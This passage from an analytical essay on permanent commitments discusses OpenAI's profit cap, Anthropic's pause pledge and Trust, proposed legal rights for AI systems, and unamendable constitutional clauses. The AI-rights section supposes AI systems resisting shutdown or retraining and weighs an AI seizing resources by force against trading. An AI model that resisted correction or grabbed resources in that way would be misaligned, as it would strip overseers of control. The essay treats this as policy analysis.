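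The best penalty for reversal is therefore larger than the temptation to break the promise and smaller than the harm from keeping a failed arrangement. The political economist Susanne Lohmann reached a similar result for monetary policy in 1992. In her model, a government does best if it can overrule its independent central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so, which limits overrides to extreme conditions. Permanence is necessary only when the temptation is about as large as the disaster that repeal would correct, because any penalty large enough to prevent a broken promise would then also prevent a needed repeal.

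A government can also promise to compensate anyone who loses from a change. Breaking its commitment then costs the government more, but for society the compensation is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to the people who relied on the commitment.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes". According to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, the cap was later set to rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years and more than 9,500 times after 25.

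In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh both a stated public purpose and its shareholders' interests. OpenAI (2024) said that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but that major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors willing to provide that much wanted ordinary shares. The first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

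A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". The revised plan still dropped the profit cap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but that there were now many strong competitors.

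OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued its stake at about $130 billion and stressed that the Foundation would have this money before AGI arrives. If OpenAI succeeds only moderately, the Foundation may well do better than under the cap, because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their limits. But if OpenAI earns the enormous profits the cap was meant for, the Foundation will receive about a quarter of them instead of nearly everything above the limits.

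The attorneys general did not object to the plan, on several conditions that appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
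- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. Its board tried to in November 2023 by dismissing Altman. The board had the legal power to change course but lacked the practical means. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

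The new conditions also allow the nonprofit to give up control of the company. That control comes from a special class of shares, and California's agreement lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to surrender them. Only two of that board's members have to be people who don't also sit on the company's board. California would get three weeks' notice of a plan to surrender control, but the agreement gives it no explicit veto, so to stop the plan it would have to rely on its general powers over charities.

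OpenAI kept only the part of its 2019 promise that an outsider could defend. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Neither state made the profit cap a condition, and nobody else could insist on it on behalf of the future public that would have gained from it.

### Anthropic's pledge and its Trust

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace and the world may become more dangerous. It replaced the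 pledge with a promise to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

The case against the change is that competition was foreseeable without new evidence. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping would hurt a company most, which is when rivals are close behind. Employees who joined Anthropic because of the pledge, or legislators who thought it made a law less urgent, had relied on a commitment that the company could withdraw on its own.

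Anthropic and OpenAI both said their decisions were a response to changed circumstances, while critics saw companies giving in to commercial pressure. Both accounts can be true, because the industry's growth changed the circumstances and also increased the commercial pressure. Making the original pledge permanent might not have been wise, if Anthropic is right about what happens when one developer stops alone. A promise to pause whenever the other leading developers do, with outside verification, would have been easier to keep and would have given rivals a reason to make the same promise.

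Anthropic also has an institution that is meant to outlast changes of mind. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in the company, who choose some of its directors and were to choose a majority in time. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, there are three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the company's board can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the other stockholders can agree on a change.
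- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

The supermajority of stockholders needed to change the Trust was to grow as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience. The rising threshold fits the option-value argument well, since it makes the Trust easiest to correct when people know least about it. But the Trust exists partly to restrain the stockholders, who hold the final power to change it. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the size of the majorities, so outsiders could not judge how well the Trust was protected. Selling shares to the public could make a supermajority harder to assemble, because small shareholders often do not vote. It could also bring in large investors with less patience for the Trust.

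### Rights that AI systems could rely on

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for lasting commitments to AI systems themselves. They consider capable systems whose goals conflict with human goals. People might shut down or retrain such a system, so it has reason to resist before they can. People know this, so they have reason to act first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other.

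Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Humans and AI systems could then trade with each other, and each would lose something by destroying the other. The argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious or deserve rights. As Schelling pointed out about companies, the ability to make enforceable promises is useful to everyone who deals with the holder.

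A right that people can cancel at any moment gives an AI system little reason to cooperate. Suppose the system gains 10 a year from trade, and could instead seize resources by force for a one-time gain of 50. If its rights survive each year with probability p, the expected total value of trade is 10/(1 − p), which exceeds 50 only if p is above 80%. Trade is worth 200 if p is 95%, but only about 33 if p is 70%.

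North and Weingast explain why the prospect of future benefits may not be enough to make someone keep a promise. Kings who wanted to borrow again had a reason to repay, but during a war for survival they cared much less about later loans and often defaulted. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it within months similarly has less reason to keep an agreement for the sake of later benefits, whatever the law promises. So does a government that believes an AI system is about to attack.

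The main reply to Salib and Goldstein is that granting such rights early may itself be the most serious irreversible step. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in December 2025 that rights for AI systems would eventually mean that people were not allowed to shut them down. Systems that can own property may come to hold a large share of it, especially if developers can copy them cheaply, and their trading partners would defend the arrangement. If people then discovered that the systems were dangerous, they would have to confiscate a large part of the economy from owners able to resist. Taking back the rights would also be a serious wrong if the systems turned out to have interests that mattered morally.

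Permanent rights may also limit what people can do to an AI system without limiting what it can do to them. A system much stronger than any government does not need courts to protect its property and may gain little from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein's argument is most convincing for a period in which neither side can easily defeat the other, and a temporary law could cover that period.

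Governments could also make particular promises durable without making the whole institution permanent, just as the Boston freight railway's contracts outlived its charter. A legislature could let AI systems sign contracts for up to five years, with a human trustee holding their payments, and guarantee that courts would enforce every existing contract even if it later banned new ones. A system would then have a reason to keep its contracts. It would not have the general reason for peace that Salib and Goldstein want, but a mistake would do much less harm.

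### Clauses that nobody may amend

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's approval. The act received the two-thirds majority required to amend the constitution, after the police had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against it. West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, therefore put some principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) forbids any change that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the basic principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

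Many countries have since adopted clauses of this kind. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found them in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, and in 54% of those adopted between 1989 and 2013.

A written ban on amendment makes a commitment harder to reverse, but not impossible. Portugal's 1976 constitution, which followed a left-wing revolution, made collective ownership of the main means of production unamendable. In 1989 parliament amended the list of protected provisions to remove it. Honduras's constitution had an unamendable clause against the re-election of presidents, but the Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term.

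Permanent commitments can also protect something terrible. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865. If the earlier amendment had been ratified, abolition would have required violating the Constitution.

Germany's clause is easier to defend because it mainly prevents one majority from taking choices away from every later one, for example by abolishing elections. A constitution might similarly forbid any government to build a police force of AI systems that obey one person whatever the courts decide, or to give an AI system the final say over whether people may replace it. Suppose a government has a 1% chance each year of taking such a step if the law allows it, and a 0.2% chance if the constitution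 forbids it. The ban would then reduce the chance of it happening within a century from 63% to 18%.

A permanent ban on abolishing elections removes one choice to protect all the later ones. Locking in openness this way looks inconsistent, because it is a permanent decision meant to prevent permanent decisions, but John Stuart Mill defended a similar restriction in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give up being free.

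The reasoning requires some distrust of later people. Anyone who supports a permanent ban is predicting that later governments would sometimes use the banned option badly, and that the harm would outweigh the benefits of the times they used it well. That prediction is plausible for a ban on abolishing elections, but much less plausible for most questions about how to license AI developers or who should manage a company.

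People also disagree about what keeps choices open. The Portuguese revolutionaries thought collective ownership was a condition of freedom, and their opponents thought the same of private property. Somebody has to interpret an unamendable clause, and legislators who dislike the interpretation cannot change the clause to correct it. In 1973 India's Supreme Court decided by seven votes to six that Parliament could not alter the "basic structure" of the constitution, although the text contained no such limit. The decision has protected Indian democracy from its governments, but it also gave unelected judges the final authority to decide what the basic structure is.

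### Tests for accepting permanence

A proposal for a permanent commitment should pass all of these tests:

1. **Somebody has to act differently because of it.** Supporters should name the people who need the promise and explain what they would do if it lasted only ten years. Investors in computer chips that wear out or become obsolete within about six years do not need a promise that lasts for forty.
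2. **The gain has to be larger than the flexibility it replaces.** In the legislature's example, this means more than 48 − 0.4c, with an honest estimate of c.
3. **Nothing cheaper would earn the same trust.** The alternatives include a fixed term, compensation, a second body whose consent is necessary, and a guarantee for existing contracts only.
4. **The party with the most to gain from breaking the promise cannot do so alone.** OpenAI's profit cap failed this test. The nonprofit's control of the company passes it only in part, because the nonprofit's board can give the control away.
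5. **The people who make the commitment also bear its limits.** If they mostly restrict others, as Elster suspected of constitutions, those others should have a say in the decision.
6. **There is little left to learn about the point it settles.** It is hard to imagine a discovery about AI that would make it right to end elections for good. New evidence could easily change the right limit on computing power, or the right rule on who pays when an agent causes harm.
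7. **People could live with it if it proved to be a mistake.** A ban on one narrow act usually does less damage when it is wrong than a detailed scheme that everyone has to follow.
8. **One difficult exit remains.** Even the Basic Law has one, because Article 146 lets the German people replace the whole constitution by a free decision. A slow procedure, such as votes in two successive parliaments followed by a referendum, takes little away from a promise, and it gives people who can no longer bear the commitment an alternative to breaking the law.
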